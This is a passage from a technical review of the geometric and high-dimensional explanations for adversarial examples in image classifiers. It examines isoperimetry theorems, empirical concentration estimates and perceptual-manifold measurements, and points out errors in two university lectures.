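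Gilmer and colleagues trained one network, with two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU units, on 50 million points. It then classified 20 million new points without error. They attacked it with a version of PGD that returned to the sphere after every step, so every attacked point still belonged to its class. The attack found errors close to typical points. On the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error was 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. When they repeated the training with fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

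Errors can be this rare and still this close because of isoperimetry. The classical theorem is that a ball has the smallest surface of all bodies with a given volume. For much the same reason, a ball grows least when you add a thin layer all over it. On a sphere, the shape that grows least is a cap, the part cut off by a flat plane. So if a classifier must have some errors, gathering them in one cap keeps them as far as possible from everything else.

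This works well in three dimensions. A cap that covers 0.01% of an ordinary sphere is a tiny patch around a pole, and a random point is about 1.3 away from it on average. It works badly in 500 dimensions, because almost the whole surface lies near the equator. A point on the unit sphere has 500 coordinates whose squares add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is only about $1/\sqrt{500} \approx 0.045$. The height of a random point above the equator is one of these coordinates, and it roughly follows a normal distribution with that standard deviation. A cap that contains 0.01% of the points must begin 3.72 standard deviations up, at a height of about 0.17. Most points are near height zero, so they are about 0.17 from the cap.

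Gilmer and colleagues turned this into a bound for any model. Let $\mu$ be the error rate on the inner sphere, $n$ the number of dimensions and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. The average distance $d$ to the nearest error is then at most about

$$d \approx \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With $\mu = 0.0001$ and $n = 500$, this is $3.72/22.4 \approx 0.17$. Two random points on the unit sphere are about 1.41 apart, because random directions in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. So wherever the classifier's errors are, the nearest one is less than an eighth as far away as a typical data point.

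The same picture explains why random noise is much weaker than an attack. A step of 0.17 straight towards the cap reaches it, but a step of the same length in a random direction typically changes the height by only about 0.007.

The bound also means that making a classifier more robust on this task requires a far lower error rate. At an error rate of 1%, the average distance can be at most about 0.10. Doubling that distance requires an error rate below two in a million.

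To see how close real networks come to the bound, Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on different amounts of data. The largest had eight layers and 29 million parameters. For every network that made enough errors to measure, the average distance to an error was close to the maximum that its error rate allowed. These networks were therefore little more vulnerable to attacks than their error rates required. For the network with no errors in 20 million points, the average distance was slightly shorter than it had to be, since even an error rate of one in ten million would allow a distance of about 0.23.

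A smaller design, which Gilmer and colleagues called the quadratic network, partly explains why such accurate networks make any errors at all. Its decision depends on 500 coefficients, and it classifies every point correctly if all of them lie between about 0.59 and 1. After training on 50 million points, all of them did, and the network had no adversarial examples. After training on one million points, it still made no errors on 20 million test points, but well over half of its coefficients were outside the range. The errors from these coefficients cancel out on a typical point, but an attacker looks for a direction in which they don't.

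Gilmer and colleagues also started the quadratic network from a perfect solution and continued ordinary training. The average loss fell, but adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps. So ordinary training can introduce these errors as well as fail to remove them, at least on this task.

Adversarial examples are therefore not inevitable on the spheres, since the perfect quadratic network has none. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) incorrectly describes the experiment as showing that adversarial examples exist even for an optimal classifier.

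*Limitations of Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2018) extended the argument from spheres to a large family of distributions, including Gaussians. Its theorem uses a noise level $\sigma$, which for a Gaussian class is the standard deviation in the direction where the class varies most. If a classifier with 3,072 inputs, as on CIFAR-10, gets 1% of such a class wrong, then by the theorem's bound an attacker who can change every input by $0.11\sigma$ reduces its robust accuracy on that class to 1% or less. This is still a result about imperfect classifiers, and Dohmatob notes in his teaching slides, *Limits on Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (2019), that the theory "fails for perfect classifiers".

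### Any classifier, on data from a smooth generator

Chan's main theorem does cover perfect classifiers. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) achieves this by measuring how far an image is from the nearest image that the classifier labels differently, whether or not either label is correct.

They made three assumptions. First, every image $x$ comes from a generator $g$, a function that turns a list $z$ of $d$ independent standard normal numbers into an image. The image generators of the time, known as generative adversarial networks, work this way. Second, the generator is smooth, so that a small change in $z$ makes only a small change in the image:

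$$\|g(z) - g(z')\| \le L\,\|z - z'\|$$

The constant $L$, called the Lipschitz constant, is the generator's maximum slope, though the paper also allows a looser kind of smoothness. Third, the classifier gives no single label to more than half of the generated images.

Let $r(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest generated image with a different label. Then for any distance $\eta$,

$$\Pr\big[r(x) \le \eta\big] \;\ge\; 1 - \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\; e^{-\eta^2/(2L^2)}$$

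Chan works this out for a distance of $\eta = 2L$, twice the Lipschitz constant. The exponential is then $e^{-2} \approx 0.135$, and the right-hand side is $1 - 1.25 \times 0.135 \approx 0.83$. So an attacker can change the label of at least about 80% of all images by moving them no farther than $2L$.

The proof works with the lists $z$. Suppose there are two labels and each gets half of the lists. By the Gaussian version of the isoperimetric theorem, a flat boundary through the centre keeps the lists farthest from the other label. One such boundary separates positive from negative values of the first number, $z_1$, so a list's distance from it is $|z_1|$. Since $z_1$ is standard normal, about 95% of lists are within 2 of this boundary, however many numbers each list contains. Any other boundary that divides the lists equally has at least as many lists within 2 of it. Moving a list by 2 moves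 the image by at most $2L$. The theorem's figure of 0.83 is lower than 95% because it comes from a simplified formula that covers any number of labels.

High dimension matters because a list of $d$ standard normal numbers has a length of about $\sqrt{d}$, which grows with $d$, while the distance to the boundary stays the same. Fawzi and colleagues rescale the images so that their average length is also about $\sqrt{d}$. If $L$ is 1, a perturbation of $2L$ is about 20% of an image's length when $d$ is 100, and 2% when $d$ is 10,000. Chan writes that $L$ is "normally" much smaller than $\sqrt{d}$. This is another assumption about the generator, and the conclusion that the perturbation is small depends on it.

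The paper also has a theorem about transfer, which the lecture omits. Suppose two classifiers disagree on at most a fraction $\delta$ of the images, and neither gives any one label to more than $1/2 - \delta$ of them. Then for at least $0.83 - 2\delta$ of the images, a single perturbation no longer than $2L$ changes both classifiers' labels. If they disagree on 5% of the images, that is at least 73%.

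This result lets the geometry account explain transfer without assuming that the two networks were built or trained alike. But it only proves that a shared perturbation exists. It doesn't show that an attack on one classifier would find that perturbation, as the attacks on MNIST often did, or explain why two models so often choose the same wrong label.

The theorem applies to every classifier, including a perfect one, and this causes a problem. The altered image in the theorem also comes from the generator, so a perfect classifier labels it correctly, and its new label means that it really belongs to another class. The theorem then implies that most images lie a short distance from a genuine image of a different class. Human vision is a classifier too, so people would also change their minds about most images after such small changes. Fawzi and colleagues recognise this and conclude that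 if people do resist small perturbations, natural images cannot come from a generator that is both smooth and very high-dimensional. This makes the theorem much less useful for explaining the panda and the pig, where the puzzle was that people see no difference.

### What the slides leave out

Chan says he presents the theorem in its simplest form, but his slide omits the third assumption, that no label covers more than half of the images. The theorem is false without it. Five slides later he gives a counterexample, a classifier that "always claims class 1" and is "ultimately robust" because no change to an image can change its label.

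The guarantee weakens gradually as the labels become less equally common. If a two-label classifier gives one label to 90% of the images, the paper's general formula still guarantees that at least 76% of all images are within $2L$ of a change in label. If it gives one label to 99% of the images, the guaranteed minimum is 37%.

The slide also treats $d$ as the dimension of the image. In the paper, $d$ is the length of the list $z$, and the number of pixels has a separate symbol. If a generator makes the same pictures at a higher resolution from the same 100 numbers, $d$ is still 100, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the larger images to be easier to attack.

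To make the result intuitive, Chan tells students that each pixel's perturbation is small "but the sum can be big". This is how the linearity hypothesis explains adversarial examples, but it isn't why the theorem holds, since the proof doesn't use a score that adds up the pixels.

### Large images

For the claim about large images, Chan turns to Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*. Their first theorem concerns data on the unit sphere in $n$ dimensions. Choose a class $c$ to which the classifier assigns at most half of the sphere, and take a random point $x$ from that class. With probability at least

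$$1 - V_c \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}}\; e^{-(n-1)\varepsilon^2/2}$$

either the classifier already gets $x$ wrong, or $x$ has an adversarial example within a distance $\varepsilon$, measured along the surface. The constant $V_c$ describes how concentrated the class is. It is the highest density of the class anywhere on the sphere, divided by the density of points spread evenly over the whole sphere.

The proof resembles the argument about the cap. The part of the sphere with other labels covers at least half of the surface. When that part grows by $\varepsilon$ in every direction, it covers nearly the whole sphere, and only the points still outside it are safe. For $n = 500$ and $\varepsilon = 0.17$, the safe points make up less than 0.05% of the sphere. The fraction of a class's points that are safe is at most $V_c$ times that share.

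Chan's slide has $\pi/2$ instead of $\pi/8$, which is harmless because it only doubles the subtracted term. His advice that "you can ignore the constant" $V_c$ is a more serious mistake. In the example, the guarantee disappears once $V_c$ reaches about 2,200. As far as this theorem shows, a class spread evenly over 1/2,200 of the sphere could consist entirely of safe points. The probability goes to one as the dimension grows only if $V_c$ doesn't grow fast enough to offset the effect of the added dimensions.

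Shafahi and colleagues also proved a version for images whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so that the data fill a cube. If $U_c$ is the highest density of class $c$ in the cube, then for perturbations of Euclidean length $\varepsilon$ the probability is at least

$$1 - U_c\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

The 2018 paper has $2\pi$ in the exponent, but its lemma gives $\pi$, as in the restatement by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues. The number of pixels no longer appears in the formula, but the bound still depends on it through $\varepsilon$. A change of 8/255 in every value has a Euclidean length that grows with $\sqrt{n}$, and on CIFAR-10 that length is 1.74. At that length, the theorem gives a nontrivial guarantee only if $U_c$ is below about 150,000.

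This condition is demanding. If just 18 of the 3,072 values always stayed in the same half of their range for some class, its $U_c$ would be at least $2^{18}$, or about 262,000, and the guarantee would no longer hold. For larger images with the same change per pixel, the theorem remains useful only if the share of the cube that a class occupies shrinks by less than about 0.3% with each added value. Only measurements can show whether photographs are anywhere near that spread out.

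The result also depends on the norm. For the $\ell_\infty$ budgets that most attacks on images use, the cube formula has the same form but a much smaller $\varepsilon$, and Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that the formula then gives no guarantee.

Their conclusion is milder than Chan's. They call the question whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed", because the limit on robustness depends on the data, the strength of the attacker and the norm. Every classification problem has such a limit, but it may be high.

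### Random convolutional networks

Researchers have also used isoperimetry to prove results about networks instead of data. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) uses it to prove that adversarial examples exist for untrained networks whose first layer is convolutional, which means the layer applies the same weights at every position of the input. Earlier proofs for random networks covered only fully connected ones, in which every unit receives every input.

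Daniely fixes one input and draws the network's weights at random, from a distribution that looks the same after any rotation. Rotating the input then has the same effect as rotating the weights. So a fixed input to a random network behaves like a randomly rotated input to a fixed network, and he can apply an isoperimetric theorem for the set of all rotations. If the network gives each sign to a reasonable share of the rotated inputs, nearly all of them lie close to an input that gets the opposite sign.

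With high probability, a perturbation $1/\sqrt{d}$ times as long as the input, up to a constant, changes the sign of the output, where $d$ is the number of values at each position. The result is strong when $d$ is large, but an ordinary colour photograph has only three values per pixel.

This claim is very different from "every classifier can be attacked". Fawzi and colleagues allow any classifier but make assumptions about the images, whereas Daniely allows almost any input but assumes the classifier's weights are random. His theorem covers most untrained networks of a certain kind, and training could in principle lead to one of the exceptions. The proof also shows that adversarial examples exist without providing a way to find them, unlike the earlier work on random networks by Bubeck, Bartlett and their colleagues.

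### Does robustness cost accuracy?

On the spheres, accuracy and robustness increase together, so the geometry doesn't produce the trade-off that the title of Chan's lecture suggests. The maximum distance to an error grows only as the error rate falls, so a network has to become more accurate to become much more robust. At the limit, the perfect quadratic network is both accurate and robust.

According to the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues, no classifier with reasonably balanced labels is robust, whether it is always right or guesses at random. A classifier therefore can't become robust by giving up accuracy, unless it puts nearly everything in one class.

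Some results derive a classifier's vulnerability from its ordinary errors, and others derive it from the classes alone. Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, separates the two and builds on a limit of the second kind by Bhagoji and colleagues. Suppose two classes are equally common, and images from one can be paired with images from the other so that an attacker can turn both members of a pair into the same altered image. Any classifier must give that altered image a single label, so it fails on at least one member of each pair. If 40% of the images can be paired this way, no classifier can have a robust accuracy above 80%. This cap holds even when standard accuracy is 100%, but it doesn't show that approaching the cap would lower standard accuracy.

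Chan takes his trade-off from a different paper, by Hongyang Zhang and colleagues, which introduced the training method TRADES. He connects the two halves of the lecture by asking, "If adversarial attack is unavoidable, what can we do?" Neither theorem implies that the trade-off follows from the inevitability of attacks, though a student could easily conclude that it does. Chan also tells students that a classifier can be "absolutely accurate but very vulnerable", and gives the example of a perceptron, a simple linear classifier, on classes that a straight boundary can separate. Such a classifier can be vulnerable but isn't always, as Tanay and Griffin showed with their half-black and half-white images.

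He ends by saying that new attacks and defences are the worst research projects a student could choose, and that improving ordinary accuracy in different environments is much more valuable. Greater accuracy would also be the way to make a classifier robust on the spheres, but it would not help robustness at all under the theorem that takes up the first half of his lecture.

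## Tests of the high-dimension explanation on real images

The theorems in Chan's lecture apply to photographs only if photographs are spread widely enough through the space of possible images. Nobody can write down the distribution of photographs, but several groups have estimated some of its properties from samples since 2019.

### How far errors have to spread

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, turned the geometric argument into something they could measure. Let $E$ be the set of images that a classifier gets wrong, and let $E_\varepsilon$ be that set plus everything within a distance $\varepsilon$ of it. An attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ succeeds on exactly the images in $E_\varepsilon$, provided that such small changes never alter an image's true class. Among classifiers that get at least a share $\alpha$ of images wrong, the most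 robust is the one whose error region grows least, and its robust error is

$$h(\alpha, \varepsilon) = \min_{E:\ \Pr[E] \ge \alpha} \Pr[E_\varepsilon]$$

On the spheres Gilmer and colleagues studied, the region that grows most slowly is a cap, and even a cap soon grows to cover almost the whole sphere. If the same were true of photographs, $h$ would be close to 1 for small perturbation budgets.

Nobody can search every possible region, so Mahloujifar and colleagues searched regions with simple shapes. For $\ell_\infty$ budgets, they grouped the most densely packed training images into clusters, enclosed each cluster in a box, and treated everything outside the boxes as the error region. The boxes keep the error region away from the dense clusters, which it would otherwise soon cover as it grew. They then counted how many test images lay in the region before and after it grew. Apart from sampling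 error, this method can only underestimate the robustness that geometry allows, because a better search might find a region that grows more slowly.

On CIFAR-10, "Empirically Measuring Concentration" found a region containing 5.94% of the test images, which grew to 18.13% at a budget of 8/255. The paper cites a robust error of 52.96% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. That network also makes more ordinary errors, 12.7%, so a second search used a larger region, which grew from 14.22% to 29.21%. This was still almost 24 points below the network's robust error. On MNIST, the gap was small at a budget of 0.3, with an estimated minimum robust error of 8.28% and an actual robust error of 10.70% for the network.

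A better search soon showed that the network was further from a geometric limit than the MNIST result had suggested. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, used half-spaces, which contain everything on one side of a flat boundary. The $\ell_\infty$ distance from an image $x$ to the half-space where $w \cdot x + b \le 0$ is $(w \cdot x + b)/\|w\|_1$. A half-space therefore grows slowly if images vary a lot along $w$ while $\|w\|_1$ is small. They took candidate directions from principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the images vary most.

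They first tried the method on 30,000 random points from a 784-dimensional Gaussian, where the exact answer is known. A region with half of the points must grow to at least 84.13% when every coordinate can change by one standard deviation. Their method found a region that grew to 84.18%, whereas every region found by the older method grew to cover all the points. On images, the two methods gave these results:

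| Data and budget | Boxes: before → after | Half-spaces: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.15% → 7.24% | 1.25% → 1.75% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 5.72% → 8.13% | 5.14% → 5.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5.94% → 18.13% | 5.22% → 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 5.28% → 28.83% | 5.19% → 7.34% |

So this geometry would allow a CIFAR-10 classifier with about 5% standard error to have a robust accuracy of 93.7%. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration of measure isn't an important reason why existing classifiers are vulnerable on these benchmarks.

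### Errors that a network would really make

A simple example shows why such slow-growing regions exist. Suppose a classifier is wrong on the darkest 5% of pictures and right on all the others. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can change a picture's average brightness by at most 8/255. Pictures differ in brightness by much more than that, so the attacker could push only a few more of them into the dark group. But no training method would produce this classifier, and both papers acknowledge that their best classifier may be impossible to learn.

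Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, made this objection precise. The quantity $h$ doesn't depend on the labels, so shuffling them wouldn't change it. For two Gaussian classes, they proved that the slowest-growing error region is a half-space on the far side of one class, well away from the boundary between the two classes. Any sensible classifier gets those points right and makes its mistakes near the boundary.

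They therefore considered only error regions whose images people also find ambiguous. They used CIFAR-10H, which contains many people's labels for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. An image's label uncertainty is the share of people who didn't choose the official label, plus the share who chose the most popular alternative. If the official label is "cat", and 90% of people choose "cat" and 8% choose "dog", the uncertainty is 0.10 + 0.08 = 0.18. Label uncertainty averaged less than 0.1 over all test images, but between 0.17 and 0.23 over the images that leading robust networks misclassified.

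For a classifier with at least 8% standard error, the estimated limit on robust accuracy at 8/255 fell from about 90% to about 82% when the error region was required to have an average uncertainty of at least 0.17. The best network at the time had a robust accuracy of 66%, so ambiguous images account for perhaps a third of the gap between that network and the 90% geometric limit. Like the 90% estimate, the 82% estimate comes from a search over simple shapes, so it isn't a proven ceiling, and a better search could raise it.

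Networks have narrowed the gap since then, but slowly. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* reports a robust accuracy of 71.07% for a network published in 2023, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks a 2024 network first on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models. Something other than concentration must cause the remaining gap. Better training might close it, or there might be another obstacle to learning a robust classifier.

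### Classes that fill almost none of the space

These estimates concern classifiers that make errors. Chan's main theorems also cover perfect classifiers, and for those, what matters is how much of the space each class fills.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proved that a robust classifier can exist only if the data fill very little of it. They call such data "concentrated", which is confusing, because concentration of measure is strongest for data that are spread out evenly. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues avoid the clash by calling the data localized. A class is localized if some set $S$ contains at least a share $1-\delta$ of it and

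$$\mathrm{Vol}(S) \le C\, e^{-n\varepsilon}$$

where $n$ is the number of input values and $C$ is a constant. If any classifier has a robust error of at most $\delta$ against perturbations of Euclidean length $\varepsilon$, then at least one class must be localized in this sense.

The proof removes a layer of thickness $\varepsilon$ from the edge of the region the classifier assigns to a class. The points that remain are the safe ones, because they are more than $\varepsilon$ from the edge. In many dimensions, almost all of the volume is in the removed layer. For example, removing a layer 0.01 thick from a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions leaves only $0.99^{3072} \approx 4 \times 10^{-14}$ of its volume. For nearly all of the class to be safe, it has to fit into what's left.

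Localization alone doesn't guarantee a robust classifier, because two classes could occupy the same tiny set. Pal and colleagues therefore also require the sets to lie apart. If at most a share $\gamma$ of each class is within $2\varepsilon$ of the other classes' sets, some classifier has a robust error of at most $\delta + \gamma$. This classifier assigns each class its own set plus a margin of $\varepsilon$ around it, with adjustments where the margins overlap.

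Their example uses the unit sphere, where Shafahi and colleagues had proved that adversarial examples are hard to avoid. The first class lies within a distance of 0.1 of a point $P$ on the sphere, with every distance from 0 to 0.1 equally likely. The second class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The first class's density is unbounded near $P$, so the theorem's constant $V_c$ is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. A flat boundary at a distance of 0.1 from $P$ separates the classes perfectly. An attacker who can move points by 0.01 succeeds on only a tenth of the first class and, in high dimensions, on almost none of the second. If the classes are equally common, the robust accuracy is about 95%.

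This is consistent with the earlier theorems, which assume data without such sharp peaks. But it doesn't provide a way to find a robust classifier for photographs. Pal and colleagues constructed a robust classifier only for the special case of data near several low-dimensional flat subspaces, and tested it on MNIST.

### The same pictures at several resolutions

In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the theorems' assumptions and predictions. They used photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed (VegSeed), photographs of 30 kinds of food (Food-30), and pictures made by ten AI image generators (ResynthDB), where the task was to name the generator. They shrank the same pictures to several sizes, which changed the number of input values but not the content. Earlier comparisons of image sizes had mostly used data sets with different content.

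To measure localization, they enclosed each class in the smallest box aligned with the directions in which its images vary, and computed

$$\lambda = -\frac{\ln \mathrm{Vol}(\text{box})}{n}$$

For the seed photographs, the average $\lambda$ was 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 × 96. The share of the cube that a class fills therefore shrinks by 55% per input value at the smaller size and by about 95% at the larger. At 8/255, the cube theorem of Shafahi and colleagues stops being useful when the shrinkage reaches only about 0.3%. At a $\lambda$ of 0.80, the theorem guarantees something only if the attacker changes a typical pixel by half of the full brightness range.

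The estimates of $\lambda$ are rough. The method needs more images than there are input values, so the researchers made dozens of flipped, rotated, cropped or filtered copies of each original. Copies of a few hundred photographs can't represent all possible photographs of a seed. But the assumption fails by so much that a moderate error in the volumes wouldn't change that result.

The prediction that larger images are easier to attack held anyway. The researchers trained 192 networks, covering four designs, each with no defence and with each of three defences, at four image sizes from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels, on three data sets. They then measured the mean squared change per pixel value that an attack needed to fool each network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The results for the most robust network at each size were as follows.

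| Data set | 64 × 64 | 400 × 400 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.000667 | 0.0000432 | about 15-fold |
| Food-30 | 0.000316 | 0.0000568 | about 6-fold |
| ResynthDB | 0.0000711 | 0.0000031 | more than 20-fold |

The larger images have 39 times as many values. If the cube theorem applied with a fixed limit on density, the Euclidean length of a successful perturbation would stay about the same and the mean squared change would fall 39-fold. When Tanay and Griffin enlarged handwritten digits, the change per pixel didn't fall. The results for photographs are between these two, possibly because a real photograph gains detail at higher resolution, unlike an enlarged digit. The effect was strongest for the AI-generated pictures, where the networks probably have to rely on the faintest cues.

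Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also proved that forcing one particular wrong label should require relatively little extra change to the image in high dimensions, as long as every label covers a fixed share of the cube. The targeted attack on the seed photographs needed 3.8 times the mean squared change of the ordinary attack at 64 × 64, and 2.3 times at 400 × 400. The ratio also fell for the food photographs, but for the AI-generated pictures it fell and then rose. This theorem also assumes a limited density, so it can't explain the results for images that violate the assumption.

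They conclude that high-dimensional geometry "alone may be insufficient" to explain adversarial examples, and leave open whether the cause is the geometry together with the data or the design of the networks. Their experiment can't distinguish these explanations because they trained a different network for each resolution.

### What a network accepts as a cat

If photographs of a class fill so little of the space, the high-dimensional set might instead be the inputs that the network assigns to the class. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli proposed this in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (March 2026). They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as all inputs that the network assigns to that class with a probability above 0.9. They sampled it by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the probability passed 0.9.

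They measured its dimension in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ of the samples along their principal directions:

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

If the samples vary equally in $k$ directions and not at all in the others, the first measure equals $k$. The second measure uses the distances from each sample to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In $d$ dimensions, the median ratio of the second distance to the first is $2^{1/d}$, which is 2 on a line, 1.035 in 20 dimensions and 1.0014 in 500, so ratios closer to 1 indicate a higher dimension. This method gives only a lower bound for high-dimensional sets, because an accurate estimate would need an impractically large number of samples.

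For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% standard accuracy and no robust accuracy, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of 3,072, and the neighbour method gave at least 500. For the natural images of a class, the participation ratio was about 10 and the neighbour method gave about 20. On ImageNet, a standard network's participation ratio was above 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural images. CLIP, a model that matches images to text, had a ratio above 135,000 for "a photo of a bedroom" and about the same for a string of random letters.

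Random noise varies equally in all 3,072 directions, so if a network needs only a tiny change to call a noise image a cat, the samples will keep nearly all of that variation. The figure of 3,060 therefore mostly shows that almost any noise image is close to one the network calls a cat. That is a striking fact about the network, but 3,060 isn't the dimension of a surface in the usual sense. The comparison with people is also uneven, since people recognise a cat in many pictures that aren't natural photographs, such as a photograph with some noise added.

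An older measurement that didn't start from noise supports the high figure. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) searched for a target class only within random flat slices through training images from other classes. A random line in three-dimensional space usually misses another line but hits a plane, because two such objects generally meet only if their dimensions add up to at least three. Similarly, if random slices of a few dozen dimensions reliably hit a class's region, the region's dimension must be within a few dozen of the full space's. The estimated dimension was above 3,000 for every CIFAR-10 class.

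To explain how high dimension could make a network fragile, Salvatore and colleagues calculated the distance from a random image to a randomly placed ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions in a space of $D$. Each coordinate of a uniformly random image has a variance of 1/12, and so does each coordinate of the ellipsoid's centre, so their difference has a variance of 1/6. In the $D - d$ directions where the ellipsoid has no extent, nothing reduces that difference. In the other $d$ directions, the ellipsoid's effective radius $R$ makes up some or all of it:

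$$\mathbb{E}[\text{distance}^2] \approx \frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R\right\}^2$$

With $D = 3{,}072$ and a low $d$, the squared distance is about 500, nearly as much as between two random images. In their simulation, it fell to about 50 for a full-dimensional ellipsoid. The formula gives only about 11 for that case because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere. Even a squared distance of 50 means a distance of about 7, four times the longest perturbation that a budget of 8/255 allows. The ellipsoid therefore shows why a class gets closer as its dimension rises, but the class is still too far away for a typical attack to reach.

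### Eighteen networks

If this explanation is right, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional manifolds. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most from RobustBench, and found a clear negative correlation between dimension and robust accuracy. The most robust networks had an average participation ratio, a measure of dimension, of about 250. Random noise was also farther from their manifolds. Its squared distance was around 600 for the lowest-dimensional manifolds and close to zero for the highest-dimensional ones. A few samples from the most robust networks looked like real animals. In the network with 71.07% robust accuracy, these came from the deer, dog and horse classes, which had participation ratios of 80, 133 and 140.

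All 18 networks take 3,072 input values and classify the same kinds of photographs, yet the dimension of their manifolds varies more than tenfold. Neither the input size nor the data can explain that difference, so it must come from the trained networks. This matters because training can change which inputs a network classifies as a cat, while the input dimension can't change unless the images do.

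The correlation doesn't show that lower dimension makes a network robust. None of the 18 networks had been trained to reduce dimension, and adversarial training could produce robustness and lower dimension separately. The sampling method could also produce the correlation. Noise must change more before a robust network classifies it as a cat, so the network's samples keep less of the original noise and their participation ratio falls. The threshold of 0.9 is also stricter for robust networks, which give correctly classified test images a probability of about 60 to 70%, compared with 95% or more for many ordinary networks.

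Some results don't fit the high-dimension explanation well. One network had a robust accuracy of 43.21% even though its class manifolds had ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, so a network can become fairly robust without low-dimensional manifolds. Fort and colleagues found that better and more robust networks had higher-dimensional class regions, although they measured dimension differently and tested robustness to corrupted images instead of attacks. A better test would be to train networks to have low-dimensional manifolds, without using adversarial examples in training, and then attack them. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did this kind of experiment for curvature.

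### Is there a permanent limit?

The theorems give no reason to expect a permanent limit on the robustness of image classifiers near today's results. The theorems about imperfect classifiers allow far more robustness on CIFAR-10 than any network has reached, and the cube theorem requires classes that fill much more of the space than photographs do. The half-space estimates also allow a classifier that is both 95% accurate and almost as robust, so this geometry doesn't force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. None of these measurements shows whether any training method can find such a classifier.

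## A University of Washington lecture, 2019: four possible answers

In autumn 2019, Jerry Li taught *Robustness in Machine Learning (CSE 599-M)*, a University of Washington course for graduate students who wanted to do research in the area. In the notes to its eleventh lecture, *The four worlds hypothesis* (2019), he calls the question of why adversarial examples exist "ill-formed" and sketches four possible answers without trying to settle it. A robust classifier for photographs may not exist. One may exist, but learning it may take more data than anyone has. The data may be sufficient, but finding the classifier may take too much computation. Or perhaps "we are just dumb", and nobody has found the right method yet.

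Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn had already listed the same possibilities in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) and called them mutually exclusive. That is true if robustness is treated as all or nothing. But real networks are robust on some images and not on others, so several of these obstacles could limit them at once.

### No robust classifier exists

Li starts with a task where ordinary classification is easy and robust classification is impossible. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers. In one class, every number is $\theta$ plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. In the other, it is $-\theta$ plus the same kind of noise, where

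$$\theta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln d}{d}}$$

With 3,072 numbers, as in a CIFAR-10 image, $\theta$ is about 0.051. The sign of any single number gives the right class only 52% of the time, but the sign of the sum of all 3,072 gives it 99.77% of the time.

An attacker can subtract $2\theta$, about 0.10, from every number of an input from the first class. The change is a tenth of the noise, but the attacked inputs have exactly the same distribution as genuine inputs from the second class. Whichever class a classifier assigns to such an input, it will be wrong for either the attacked inputs or the genuine ones. If the classes are equally common, no classifier can have a robust accuracy above 50%, the accuracy of always giving the same answer. A shift of $\theta$ is enough if the attacker moves both classes to the midpoint.

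More dimensions make the contrast sharper. With 150,528 dimensions, the standard error of the best classifier falls to about 0.03%, and the shift of $2\theta$ falls to 0.018. A model can't get past 50% robust accuracy even by giving up standard accuracy, so this is a hard limit and not a trade-off.

Li's other example is the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues from Chan's lecture, but his notes misstate the bound. They give $\sqrt{\pi/2}\,e^{-\omega^{-1}(\eta)^2/2}$, where $\omega$ describes how smooth the image generator is, as an upper bound on robust error, but in the original paper it is in effect an upper bound on robust accuracy. The printed version would imply that even a classifier that guesses at random has low robust error. Li's sentence below the formula describes the result correctly.

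Li objects to this first answer that people seem to be robust classifiers, "almost by definition". Bubeck and colleagues had raised the same objection.

The objection is good but not conclusive. For *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues attacked a very robust CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 and showed three people the 2,629 test images that it then got wrong. Assuming they would have classified the other 7,371 correctly, their average accuracy on the attacked test set was 90.46%. The researchers judged that 727 of the attacked images no longer fitted their labels. In 39% of those, at least two of the three people made the same mistake as the network.

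All three people belonged to the research team. Attacks on robust networks also fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones, so the study doesn't explain the panda, which everyone still sees as a panda. But it suggests that the usual budget on CIFAR-10 is large enough to impose a limit, perhaps near 90%.

### Too little data

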